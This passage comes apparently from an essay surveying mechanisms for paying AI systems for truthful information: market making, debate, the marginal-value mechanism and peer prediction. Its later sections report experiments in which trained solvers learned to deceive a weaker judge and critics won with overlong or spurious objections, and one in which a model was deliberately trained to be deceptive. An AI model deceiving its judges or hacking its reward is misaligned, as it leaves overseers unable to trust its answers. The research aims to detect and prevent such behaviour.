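A more suspicious retailer could avoid being misled. In the full example, I₂ could also have been that the bank had not agreed, which would have raised the estimate to 50%. The seller would then have mentioned it, because the two facts together would be worth 0.511. So a retailer that knows the seller has asked the bank can take silence to mean that the bank agreed, and settle on an estimate of 20%. This is Grossman and Milgrom's argument again, and it fails, as before, when the buyer doesn't know that the missing fact exists.

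Like buyers who inspect before paying, people who rate a language model's answers during training read each answer before scoring it, so at best they reward its ex-post value. This is better than rewarding an answer because it is welcome, but a careful rater who doesn't want flattery would still give a higher score to the missed payment alone.

### Buying information about information

Someone other than the seller may know about the bank's agreement. Before deciding whether to buy the first message, the retailer's agent can look for information that would improve that decision. It could then look for information about that information, and so on. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh compare two ways of organising this search.

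In *successive inspection*, each decision uses only the information bought for that decision. The agent uses a second-level message to choose among the first-level messages, then discards it. This can go wrong even when all the information is free. In one example, a person can eat raw legumes, rice or boiled legumes, and boiled legumes are the best choice. One first-level message says that legumes are toxic, and another says that rice is unhealthy. A second-level message says that boiling removes the toxins, but the person discards it before choosing what to eat.

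A person who remembered all three messages would eat boiled legumes. But under successive inspection, the person has forgotten the message about boiling by the time they choose a meal, so the best they can do is acquire the warning about toxins and eat rice. The message about boiling bears directly on the meal as well as on the other messages, but the protocol makes no use of that.

In the *Recursive Inspection Protocol*, the agent keeps whatever information it buys. It settles the deepest question first, while it can see all the offers. At each later step, it sees the undecided offers and everything it bought at deeper levels. It takes all later decisions into account when choosing each purchase. At the end, the retailer decides using only the information its agent bought.

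Suppose the seller offers the fact about the missed payment for 0.02 and a rival offers the bank's letter for 0.01, with both prices in the same units as the score.

- If the agent buys the letter, it will know about the letter when it considers the missed payment. It will buy that too, and the retailer will forecast 20%. The net gain is 0.044 − 0.03 = 0.014.
- If the agent declines the letter, it forgets the letter. It will then value the missed payment at 0.311 and buy it, and the retailer will forecast 40%. The net result is −0.047 − 0.02 = −0.067.

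The agent therefore buys the letter. It would pay up to about 0.09, so a rival that knows the missing context now has a reason to supply it.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that this recursive protocol gives the buyer an average result at least as good as any protocol in which a decision can use information offered to improve it only if the buyer has paid for that information. The average is taken before the buyer knows what offers it will receive. To prove this, they start with any rival protocol and replace its decisions one at a time with the choice that has the highest expected value at that point. No replacement can make the average result worse, and the last one turns the rival into the recursive protocol.

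The theorem compares ways of responding to the same offers, so it doesn't show whether sellers tell the truth. Sellers would choose different offers under different protocols, and the proof doesn't model their choices. A seller that knows both facts can still offer only the missed payment. If no rival knows about the letter, or the rival has agreed to keep quiet, the retailer is misled as before. The theorem also assumes a buyer that weighs evidence perfectly, unlike the models in the Information Bazaar whose choices depended on the order of the offers.

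The agent's purchases are also not the best ones in hindsight, because a buyer that made the right decision could always have saved money by deciding the same way without buying the information. The theorem's standard for a protocol is therefore its average result before the offers arrive.

In practice, the agent also has to stop inspecting at some point. The protocol fixes the number of levels in advance and counts the prices of the messages but not the cost of reading them. If reading were free, the buyer would always want to inspect further. *Paying to Know* (2026), which imagines shopping agents that pay small sums for verified facts about products, says the central open problem is choosing what to buy next and when to stop. It suggests that the agent consult its owner when the cost of further investigation approaches the value at stake.

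For training AI models, where each message is generated at some expense, Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh instead propose the marginal-value mechanism. It fixes the problem in the bankruptcy example by paying for the correction too.

### Leaks and copies

Deleting declined offers doesn't keep them entirely secret, because the client still learns what the agent decided. Suppose the retailer's agent buys a report on the logs only if it contains good news, since bad news wouldn't change the retailer's plans. If the agent doesn't buy the report, the retailer can infer without paying that the news was bad.

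A dishonest retailer could also avoid paying for good news. It could tell its agent to always decline the expensive report, but to buy an unrelated $1 item if the report was favourable. The retailer would then get the information in a $1 million report for 50 cents on average. To prevent this, the market has to control the agents' instructions as well as their memories.

A single decision to buy or decline can convey only one yes-or-no answer. That is all the retailer needs to choose between moving and staying, but it would be little use to someone who wanted the design of a new engine. Inspection followed by forgetting therefore protects long, detailed information better than short answers. Even detailed information can leak piece by piece if a buyer can inspect it repeatedly under different names.

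A seller's price list can also let buyers get information for less than its listed price. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) warns that buyers may combine several cheap products to recover the content of an expensive one, and can open several accounts to do it. If a seller charges $10,000 for the results of the supplier's last ten migrations but answers questions about single migrations for $500 each, a buyer can get all ten results for $5,000, so the seller can't sell the full set for more than that.

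After a sale, the buyer can copy the information at almost no cost. Suppose 20 retailers are considering the same supplier, and each would pay $200 for a report on its logs. Together they would pay $4,000, enough to cover the $2,000 it costs to read the logs. But if the first buyer passes the report on to the others, the seller earns only $200. Copying can therefore leave the seller with no reason to find out the truth, though it doesn't make lying more profitable than telling the truth.

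Both problems are less serious in training, because the developer decides which models and raters see each message, and a model's reward for an answer doesn't shrink when other people read the answer for free.

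## Paying for changes of mind and for rebuttals

A seller that is paid the ex-post value of its information earns the most by mentioning the supplier's missed loan payment and omitting the bank's agreement to the delay. To learn of the agreement, the buyer has to make it profitable for someone to overturn the first impression. It can pay one seller for every change of mind or pay other sellers for rebuttals.

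### A fee for every change of mind

In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Katja Grace suggests paying a seller of information a fixed fee each time the buyer changes their mind within an agreed period. The buyer has a yes-or-no question, and the seller has a lot of evidence but can't be trusted to show all of it. The buyer can check that each piece of evidence is real, but a seller who chooses which pieces to show can probably still make a case for either answer.

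Suppose the seller stops while the buyer holds an answer that the full evidence would overturn. If the seller then showed the rest of its evidence, the buyer would change its mind and owe another fee. A seller that wants as many fees as possible will therefore never stop at the wrong answer.

An example is easiest to follow in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 50% corresponds to 0, and each independent piece of evidence adds to or subtracts from the total. Suppose the retailer starts with log-odds of −1 that the new platform will succeed, and will move to it only if the chance of success is above its break-even point of 60%, or log-odds of about 0.4. The seller holds three documents, which shift the log-odds by +2, −3 and +4, and earns $1,000 each time the retailer changes its plan.

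| Document shown | Log-odds | Chance of success | Retailer's plan | Fees so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 27% | Stay | $0 |
| +2 | +1 | 73% | Move | $1,000 |
| −3 | −2 | 12% | Stay | $2,000 |
| +4 | +2 | 88% | Move | $3,000 |

The seller has earned three fees and brought the retailer to +2, the verdict the full evidence supports. It would have earned only one fee by showing both favourable documents first, and would have given up $1,000 by stopping after the unfavourable document.

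The retailer reaches the right decision but not necessarily the right probability. If the seller also held a minor document worth −1, showing it last would lower the estimate from 88% to 73% without changing the plan. The seller would earn nothing for showing it, and so might leave it out.

### How large the fee has to be

A seller that is thinking of stopping early weighs one more fee against everything it would gain by stopping. It continues if

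F × h > B + C

where F is the fee, h is the chance that the remaining evidence will change the buyer's mind, B is the seller's outside interest in stopping, and C is the cost of showing the rest. The fees it has already earned make no difference, because it keeps them either way. In the example, a competitor of the supplier could buy the seller's silence about the third document for slightly more than $1,000, although the seller would have earned $3,000 in all. If the third document cost $1,200 to certify, it would stay hidden even without a bribe.

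Grace proposes paying enough to overcome outside interests. She also points out that the buyer doesn't have to weigh evidence perfectly, as long as there is some chance that the full evidence will change its mind. A retailer that overlooks good evidence half the time can compensate by doubling the fee.

The buyer also has to admit when it has changed its mind. It could listen to all the evidence, claim to be unmoved and keep its money. To prevent this, Grace proposes that the buyer must act on the last belief it stated when the period ends. The retailer could sign a contract to do so. If it put the probability at 88% but claimed that it still wanted to stay where it was, it would save a $1,000 fee but lose a move worth $2.8 million on average.

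Paying a seller for changing the buyer's mind is harder when the buyer can't check the evidence. A seller that can forge documents can keep changing the buyer's mind, collect as many fees as it likes, and stop at whichever answer suits it. Most of what a language model says in reply to a question is argument or unsupported assertion, which the buyer can't verify as it would a certified document.

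The fee also gives the seller no reason to look for evidence that confirms the buyer's opinion. If the retailer already plans to stay put and the logs will probably support that plan, the seller has little to gain by spending $2,000 to read them.

### Market making

A seller that can divide its evidence into small pieces can make the buyer pay far more for the same conclusion. Suppose the seller splits the three documents into separate facts. It first shows enough favourable facts to move the retailer's estimate from −1 to +0.5. It then alternates unfavourable and favourable facts worth 0.2 each, moving the estimate back and forth across the break-even point until the unfavourable facts run out. The retailer still ends at +2, but it has changed its plan 31 times and owes $31,000. According to Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), the AI researcher Paul Christiano eventually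 judged Grace's scheme untenable because of this kind of splitting.

Limiting the number of fees would not solve the problem. If the retailer paid for at most two changes of mind, the seller could stop at −2, the wrong answer. Making each fee 10% smaller than the last would keep the total bill below $10,000, but the thirty-first fee would be only $42, so even a small bribe could stop the seller before the end.

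Hubinger's proposal avoids splitting by training the seller to optimize only the effect of its next message. It uses two models and a person who will eventually answer the question.

1. The first model, the predictor, estimates what the person will think once the exchange is over.
2. The second model, the trader, writes the message that will upset this prediction the most.
3. The predictor reads the message and predicts again. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
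4. The person reads all the messages and gives a final estimate. The predictor loses reward for the distance between its predictions and that estimate. The trader earns reward for how far each message moved the prediction.
5. After training, the developer keeps the predictor and discards the trader.

Suppose the predictor begins by repeating the retailer's current estimate of 27%. A trader that wants the largest immediate change has no reason to show the two favourable documents separately, so it shows both at once, which raises the prediction to 99%. It then shows the unfavourable document, which lowers the prediction to 88%. After many such exchanges, the predictor should learn to predict 88% at the start. The documents will then no longer change its prediction, because its prediction already accounts for them.

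The name comes from a comparison with financial markets. If a trader could profit from any argument that would move a price, a stable price would mean that no such arguments were left. The predictor's answer should therefore match what the person would think after hearing every argument that could change their mind. Hubinger extends the method to open questions by having the predictor give a probability for every answer the person might write.

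To discourage lying, he lets the trader question and inspect a copy of itself saved when it wrote an earlier message. Exposing a lie would move the prediction and earn a reward, so the trader should learn that lies get exposed.

### Objections to market making

The method trains the predictor to report what people will end up believing, but some falsehoods may be so convincing that no rebuttal can change people's minds. One commenter on Hubinger's post imagines a first message that persuades the person to ignore all the others, and says debate seems to have the same problem. Hubinger accepts that false arguments could win, though he hopes that questioning the trader will expose many of them. He also expects market making to do somewhat better than debate because it allows for every persuasive position, not only the best two. He says he doesn't hold this view very strongly.

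Another objection is that market making can require a much longer exchange than debate. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers, and the person can check only one addition of two numbers at a time. In a debate, each side states the sums of the two halves, and the debaters then do the same for whichever half they disagree about. After ten steps they reach a single number that the person can check. In market making, the person has no reason to trust a claim about half the numbers, so the trader has to show all 1,023 additions.

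Hubinger replies that the trader could quote the predictor's own answers to smaller questions. If the predictor gives sums for the two halves of a set of numbers, the person only needs to check that they add up to the total. An error in either half would give the trader another chance to profit, so the predictor should learn to add small sets correctly, then larger ones.

The commenter who raised the objection replies that this works only if every question breaks down into simpler ones. Otherwise the predictor's mistakes can support each other. The predictor might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by claiming that 2 + 5 = 8, and then use the first claim to justify the second. In arithmetic it is usually clear which question is simpler, but it is much less clear for most questions people ask an adviser. In a debate, the opponent can point out the circle if it is short enough.

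The same commenter doubts that the training would converge. Suppose a person is estimating the number of heads in a series of coin tosses, counting each unseen coin as half a head, and the trader reveals the coins one by one. Each coin changes the estimate by half a head, so the trader keeps earning as long as the predictor doesn't know the total. If the predictor gave the true total immediately, the trader would earn nothing, so it would do better to hold back some coins at random. Hubinger replies that he has in mind a short-sighted trader, which wouldn't consider how its habits affect the predictor. He concedes that ordinary training doesn't guarantee such a trader and that developers would have to add a constraint, though nobody yet knows whether it would work.

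### Experiments with market making

Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried market making with 16 language models, each playing both predictor and trader. The predictor gave a judgement with reasons and a probability, and the trader argued against it. This repeated until the predictor had given ten judgements or the last three probabilities differed by no more than 0.2. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the first judgement to the last.

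| Test | GPT models | Qwen models | Llama models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +2.7 | +6.1 | +5.0 |
| Everyday dilemmas (Scruples) | +1.2 | +6.1 | +1.1 |
| General knowledge (CommonsenseQA 2.0) | +1.0 | +6.7 | +0.9 |
| Moral common sense (ETHICS) | +1.8 | +6.0 | +0.7 |
| Justice (ETHICS) | −1.0 | +10.0 | −0.9 |

Results varied widely around the averages. One Qwen model gained 20 points on the justice questions, while accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and test. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate.

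These results provide little evidence about the payment rule. The researchers prompted the models but did not train them, so no trader ever earned anything for moving a prediction. A model may improve simply because it reconsiders its answer after hearing objections. Gho and colleagues also acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and did not test deceptive traders.

### Paying for the improvement

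Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh present their marginal-value mechanism as an extension of market making. The main difference is that a seller earns money only for changes that turn out to be improvements. The developer runs several copies of a model in turn, each with the same knowledge. Each copy may add a message or stay silent, and the exchange ends when the next copy expects to earn less by speaking than by staying silent. If xₙ is what the buyer would choose after n messages and pₙ is the cost of message n, then the seller of that message receives

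Rₙ = E[ U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) | all messages ] − pₙ

The buyer calculates this average at the end, using everything it has heard. In the bankruptcy example, when messages cost nothing, the payments are as follows.

| What the sellers say | First seller | Second seller | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mentions only the missed payment, second says nothing | 0.311 | 0 | 40% |
| First mentions only the missed payment, second adds the bank's agreement | −0.047 | 0.092 | 20% |
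| First mentions both | 0.044 | 0 | 20% |

If the first seller mentions only the missed payment, the second earns 0.092 by correcting the impression this gives and nothing by staying silent, so it speaks. Because of this threat, the first seller expects −0.047 for mentioning only the missed payment and 0.044 for telling both facts. It therefore tells both, and the second seller never has to make the correction.

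A seller can no longer earn more by splitting up its information, because the intermediate terms cancel, as they do in Hanson's prediction market. For the three documents worth +2, −3 and +4, a seller paid by the logarithmic score would earn 0.83 in total whether it showed them together or one at a time. But a seller with no rivals would earn 1.27 by leaving out the unfavourable document. Grace's fee can get a single seller to show that document, while the marginal-value mechanism requires a second seller that knows about it.

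Vincent Conitzer's *Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (2012) describes an earlier way to pay for marginal information, measured against the outcome. Sellers simultaneously report what they know, and the mechanism computes the probabilities and pays each seller for what its report adds. Conitzer proves that truthful reporting is then an equilibrium. The marginal-value mechanism has no outcome to check, so it uses the buyer's final judgement instead. If no seller mentions the bank, that judgement will be wrong, and the first seller keeps its 0.311.

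### How far the equilibrium result goes

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh claim that in equilibrium only the first seller speaks. It chooses a message that nobody can profitably add to, given that others could rebut any addition. Among such messages, it chooses the one with the highest ex-post value.

Their proof is short and has gaps. It works backwards from later sellers to earlier ones, but the mechanism deliberately sets no last seller, because with a fixed number the copies could collude to share the largest total reward. The definition of a profitable addition is also too loose. It counts any message whose value on arrival is at least zero, and since ex-post value is never negative before costs, even a free, irrelevant message would qualify. The definition has to require a strict gain. The proof also relies on an unproven claim that this value on arrival leads to the same choices as the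 payment at the end. The result is plausible and holds in the bankruptcy example, but designers shouldn't treat it as settled.

### When the truth costs too much to defend

Even if the theorem holds, the best message may not be sent. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example with two options, such as staying or moving. The better option is worth 1 and the other is worth nothing. At first, staying looks better. One cheap piece of evidence suggests that moving is better, a second cheap piece refutes the first, and a third refutes the second but costs 100 to provide. Given all the evidence, moving is better.

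If the first seller presents the case for moving, the second can refute it and earn 1. A third seller could rebut the refutation, but it would spend 100 to earn 1. The refutation therefore stands, and the first seller loses 1. The first seller knows this, so it says nothing, and the retailer does not move.

If the third piece of evidence cost less than 1, it would protect the truth without anyone having to present it. At a cost of 0.5, a third seller would net 0.5 by answering the refutation, and the second seller would then lose 1. The second seller would therefore stay silent, and the first could safely recommend moving. Defending a true answer must therefore cost less than the defender would be paid for it.

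This condition is harder to meet when the buyer pays only a fraction of the value. Suppose learning the truth would gain the retailer $2 million, and the retailer pays sellers 1% of the improvement. A defender would earn $20,000, so it wouldn't commission a $50,000 audit, although the retailer would gladly have paid for one. In training, the developer decides how much to reduce the reward for using computation, and can make the reduction small enough that defences requiring a lot of computation are still worthwhile.

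Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the buyer never loses more than some measure of the cost of defence, but they haven't done so. Even if they did, a limit of 100 would offer little protection when the whole decision is worth 1.

### Debate as a zero-sum payment

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides which is right. The winner receives 1 and the loser receives 0. If the judge sides with the true answer with probability v, the model defending it earns v on average and its opponent earns 1 − v. A model that can choose its side therefore earns more on average by defending the true answer whenever v is above one half.

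Under this payment, the two debaters share the same total however often the judge wavers, whereas Grace's seller earns more from a buyer that keeps changing its mind. But debate rewards only winning, so a debater earns nothing extra for context that helps the buyer without affecting the verdict.

Debate can also make the truth easier to defend. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that has written a large change to a program. The model's opponent claims that one function returns a wrong value. The dispute narrows to a single step, then to a call to a library, and finally to which version of the library is in use. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the program.

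A dishonest debater can exploit this narrowing by breaking an easy question into many hard ones. Its opponent may know there is a mistake but be unable to find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose without prompting in earlier experiments. An older remedy required debaters to write out the complete argument in a form people can check, which gives up most of the savings.

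Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead give the two debaters different jobs. The prover breaks its argument into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability. The prover then has to pick a claim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find an error in the probabilities, the estimator wins.

Suppose an argument needs all of its 100 steps, and one of them is false, but neither debater can tell which. The estimator gives each step a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't show that any of these estimates is wrong, but the 1% doubts add up to as much as 100%, so the estimator defeats the argument without finding the false step.

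An honest argument with 100 steps would fail in the same way if the prover couldn't show that any step deserved more than 99%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee victory to an honest prover only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't change the conclusion. The argument for a program might be stable if many overlapping tests support it. The guarantee against dishonest provers doesn't require stability, and the estimator needs only about as much computation as its opponent. As in the marginal-value mechanism, the buyer may lose some true answers, here because every argument for them is unstable.

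The theory is still changing. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, which defined stability incorrectly. The guarantees assume that the prover settles on a strategy first and the estimator then finds a good response to it, but training may not bring this about.

### Can judges recognise the truth?

All of this depends on v being above one half. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people in five experiments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When participants instead heard from a single model that argued for one answer, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change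 that could easily be due to chance. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy the most, from 45.8% to 65.3%.

If the truth wins 57.6% of verdicts, as in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, a debater would earn 0.576 on average for telling the truth and 0.424 for lying. This advantage is small, and style can reduce it. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about detective stories. Changes in style moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong. An equal loss in Carro and colleagues' experiment would leave the truth with 49% of verdicts, so liars would win slightly more often. Liu and colleagues used only manipulations that had already influenced at least one AI judge, so rhetoric that wasn't selected this way would probably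 have less effect, but training debaters to win would also select for effective rhetoric.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that although models sometimes produced more elaborate and higher-quality arguments against what they believed, they were more persuasive when arguing for it. If a debater's belief is mistaken, this persuasive advantage helps the wrong answer.

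Results with AI judges were mixed. In the tests by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may have been due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems. One model proposed an answer, a critic said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged. For three pairs, adding the critic raised a combined measure of how well the judge recognised right and wrong answers by 14 to 16 points, compared with hearing only the proposer. It had no clear effect for the other two.

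The critic helped when it recognised wrong answers better than the judge did and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A developer can test both conditions before relying on debate. In the three pairs where the critic helped, the judge approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference, so a single critique may be enough when the aim is only to grade an answer.

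### Training with a paid critic

Grading existing answers doesn't show how models behave once they learn what wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a model on difficult mathematics problems. The model played both the solver and the critic, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. Neither the judge nor the training used the correct answers.

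Without a critic, the solver learned to deceive the judge, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. The two-point gain is small, but accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is useful because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

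When Kenton and colleagues used an even weaker judge, the solver learned to deceive it sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for this. Rebuttals may therefore be more useful in training than Elasky and colleagues found them to be in grading.

The critic could also exploit the judge. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues stopped this by limiting critiques to 150 words. They also discuss a similar experiment by another group, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. They think a critic will probably learn to deceive the judge unless the designer restricts it. Their word limit has a drawback, since some real mistakes take more than 150 words to explain.

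## Comparing answers when no one can check them

Sometimes the retailer will never learn the outcome and can't judge the arguments. If several AI systems have read the logs, the retailer can still pay each one according to how its answer relates to the others'. This method, called peer prediction, works because each system's finding is evidence about what the others found.

### Why agreement isn't enough

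Paying sellers whose answers match, as in the earlier example, lets them all profit by always saying "move". It also discourages them from reporting anything unusual. Suppose many AI systems each check a different sample of the logs for a serious fault. If the platform is sound, 10% of the samples contain a serious fault, and if it is unsound, 40% do. Before any checks, the platform is equally likely to be sound or unsound.

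A seller that finds a fault puts the chance that the platform is unsound at 80%, so it expects 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% = 34% of the others to have found one. A seller that finds nothing expects 22%. If the retailer pays for matching another seller's answer, a seller that has found a fault expects to earn more by denying it, because it expects 66% of the others to report none.

### Paying for surprising answers

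In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution called the peer-prediction method. The retailer turns each seller's answer into a forecast of another seller's answer and pays the seller according to the forecast's logarithmic score. An answer of "fault" becomes a forecast that the other seller has a 34% chance of answering "fault", and an answer of "no fault" lowers that chance to 22%. These forecasts match the sellers' real beliefs, so a seller who thinks the others are truthful expects to earn the most by answering truthfully too.

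This method has two weaknesses. The retailer has to know the 10% and 40% figures in advance. There is also an equilibrium in which all the sellers say "no fault" whatever they believe, and each then scores ln 0.78 = −0.25, which is higher than the average of −0.56 when everyone is truthful.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the first weakness by asking each seller for two things: its own answer and a forecast of how the others will answer. Goel (2023), in *On the Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models*, explains how the payment works. One part rewards the accuracy of the forecast. The other part is

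ln(share of sellers who gave this answer / typical forecast of that share)

where the typical forecast is the geometric mean of all the forecasts. An answer therefore earns money if it turns out to be more common than the sellers predicted, even if only a minority gave it. The table applies this to the search for faults, assuming that everyone is truthful.

| | Platform unsound | Platform sound |
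|---|---|---|
| Share reporting a fault | 40% | 10% |
| Typical forecast of that share | 26% | 23% |
| Payment for "fault" | 0.42 | −0.83 |
| Payment for "no fault" | −0.20 | 0.16 |

A seller that has found a fault thinks the first column is 80% likely, so it expects 0.17 for reporting the fault and −0.12 for denying it. A seller that has found nothing expects 0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for inventing a fault. The retailer doesn't need to know any of the probabilities, but the sellers must start from the same ones.

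Baillon (2016), in *A market to read minds*, objects that respondents find the truth serum hard to understand and that most applications didn't explain it to them. He replaces the formula with a bet on the share of "yes" answers. People who answer yes may buy the bet, and people who answer no may sell it, at a price drawn at random. In the search for faults, those who found one would buy at any price up to 34%, while those who found nothing would sell at any price down to 22%. Someone who answered yes after finding nothing would buy at 22% or more, which leaves no profit.

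In Baillon's market, telling the truth is still the best choice when other people make mistakes, as long as people whose true answer is yes are more likely to say yes than people whose true answer is no. But if everyone gave the opposite of their true answer, they would all earn as much as if everyone told the truth. Baillon considers this unlikely because people would have to use the words against their ordinary meaning.

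When the same sellers answer many similar questions, the buyer needs neither forecasts nor probabilities. Kong and Schoenebeck analyse this setting, in which the buyer can use the answers to estimate how often sellers agree by chance. Under one rule for this setting, the peer truth serum, the buyer pays for each match one divided by how often the other sellers give that answer to similar questions. Suppose two AI systems review many suppliers, each saying "move" half of the time, and agree in 80% of cases. Truthful answers then earn 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 on average. If both always said "move", they would always match, but the frequency of that answer would be 1, so each match would earn only 1.

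### Using a language model to measure predictability

All these rules need short answers that a buyer can count. Qiu and colleagues use a rule that also works for long written answers, because a language model can assign a probability to any text. The model that does this is the *expert*. The seller whose answer earns the payment is the *source*, and the seller whose answer the expert tries to predict is the *target*. The source receives

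ln P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − ln P(target's answer)

This is how much the expert's prediction improves after it reads the source's answer. Every seller takes a turn as source and as target. The expert is a separate model, and the scheme can pay it by the logarithmic score so that it states its real probabilities.

The expert first reads three earlier questions with both sellers' answers. It then reads the new question, once with the source's answer and once without it, and each time the program records the probability the expert gives to the exact text of the target's answer. That text includes the reasoning, which is much longer than the conclusion and so accounts for most of the score.

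If the two AI systems that agree in 80% of cases are both truthful, the source earns ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470 when they agree and ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.916 when they don't, or 0.193 on average. These amounts are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The table compares this average with those of other strategies. Its last column assumes an expert that has learned from the sellers' earlier answers how they behave.

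| What the sellers do | Source's average payment if the expert assumes truthful sellers | Source's average payment if the expert has learned their habits |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Source always says "move", target is truthful | −0.223 | 0 |
| Source reverses its answers, target is truthful | −0.639 | 0.193 |
| Both reverse their answers | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| Both always say "move" | 0.470 | 0 |
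| Both follow a cue in the question that has nothing to do with the truth | 0.470 | 0.693 |

If the expert assumes that sellers are truthful, a seller loses money by being the only one to lie, so truth-telling is an equilibrium. But the sellers earn the same if they all reverse every answer, and more than twice as much if they all always say "move". An expert that learns how the sellers usually answer stops paying for the constant answer. It also stops penalising a seller that consistently reverses its answers, because it can translate them back.

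If the payment per nat is high enough, a seller does better by reading the logs than by answering blindly. Reading them earns the seller 0.416 nats more, assuming the expert believes the seller is truthful in either case. If reading costs $2,000, the payment must be at least $4,810 per nat. At that rate, a truthful seller would earn only $927 on average, so the retailer would have to add a fixed fee of about $1,073 to cover the rest of the cost.

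### What the theorems guarantee

Qiu and colleagues' first theorem assumes that all the sellers and experts share a prior, meaning that before anyone sees evidence they agree on how likely each combination of answers is. It is then an equilibrium for everyone to tell the truth, and no other equilibrium gives any seller a higher expected payment. But the theorem allows other equilibria to pay the same, such as the one in which everyone reverses their answers, so it is weaker than Qiu and colleagues' conclusion that training will make honest answers the best policy. The theorem also assumes that each seller's report depends only on its own private answer, which rules out sellers that coordinate on a cue in the question.

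The second theorem lets priors differ, provided that the sellers' and experts' priors are independent draws from one population and don't differ without limit. If there are enough of both, then with high probability no seller can gain more than a small amount ε by departing from the truth. The required number of sellers, and also of experts, is

(16K/ε) × ln(K/ε + A/δ)

where A is the number of possible answers and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. K is the sum of two limits, one on how strongly any two answers are associated and one on how much the priors differ.

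In the example with two possible answers, K is about 1.6 if priors differ by at most a factor of two. Limiting the gain from lying to 0.1 nats, with 95% probability, then requires more than 1,000 sellers and as many experts. For written answers of up to about 1,000 characters, the same formula gives more than a million of each. The proof also relies on a term that grows with 1/ε², not 1/ε, which would make the numbers several times larger. A rule may work with far fewer participants than its proof requires, but evidence for that has to come from experiments.

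### Experiments on language models

Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains, from mathematics to law. The questions had known answers, but the researchers used the answers only to measure the results. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, acted as sellers, and one had instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which is about sixty times smaller.

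The researchers first made a model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using scores from an AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

The same training had little effect on an ordinary Llama model. The experiment therefore shows that the rewards can undo deliberate deception, but not that they make a normal model more truthful. The researchers computed all the rewards before training, so the model had no chance to try new answers and discover which ones exploited the expert, the way the solver and critic did in Google DeepMind's debate experiment.

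In a separate test, Qiu and colleagues measured how well payments distinguished honest sellers from deceptive ones when the expert was much weaker than the sellers. AI judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the sellers were more than 100 times larger than the expert, and it generally worked better as the gap widened. The researchers explain that a capable expert can predict the target without help, so a seller's answer makes little difference to its prediction. A weak expert has to rely on the seller, so an honest seller helps it much more than a deceptive one.

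The honest copy of a model outscored the deceptive copy on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on which expert was paired with which sellers. One of the best results came from an expert larger than the sellers.

Detecting honesty is also easier than detecting correctness. The next table gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether the answers were right. Correlations are usually low when one variable has only two values, here right or wrong, so the comparison matters more than the size of the numbers.

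| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

The best judge did better than the best expert, so a developer with a judge nearly as capable as the sellers should probably ask the judge directly and use peer prediction only for sellers whose answers no available judge can follow.

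### Shared mistakes

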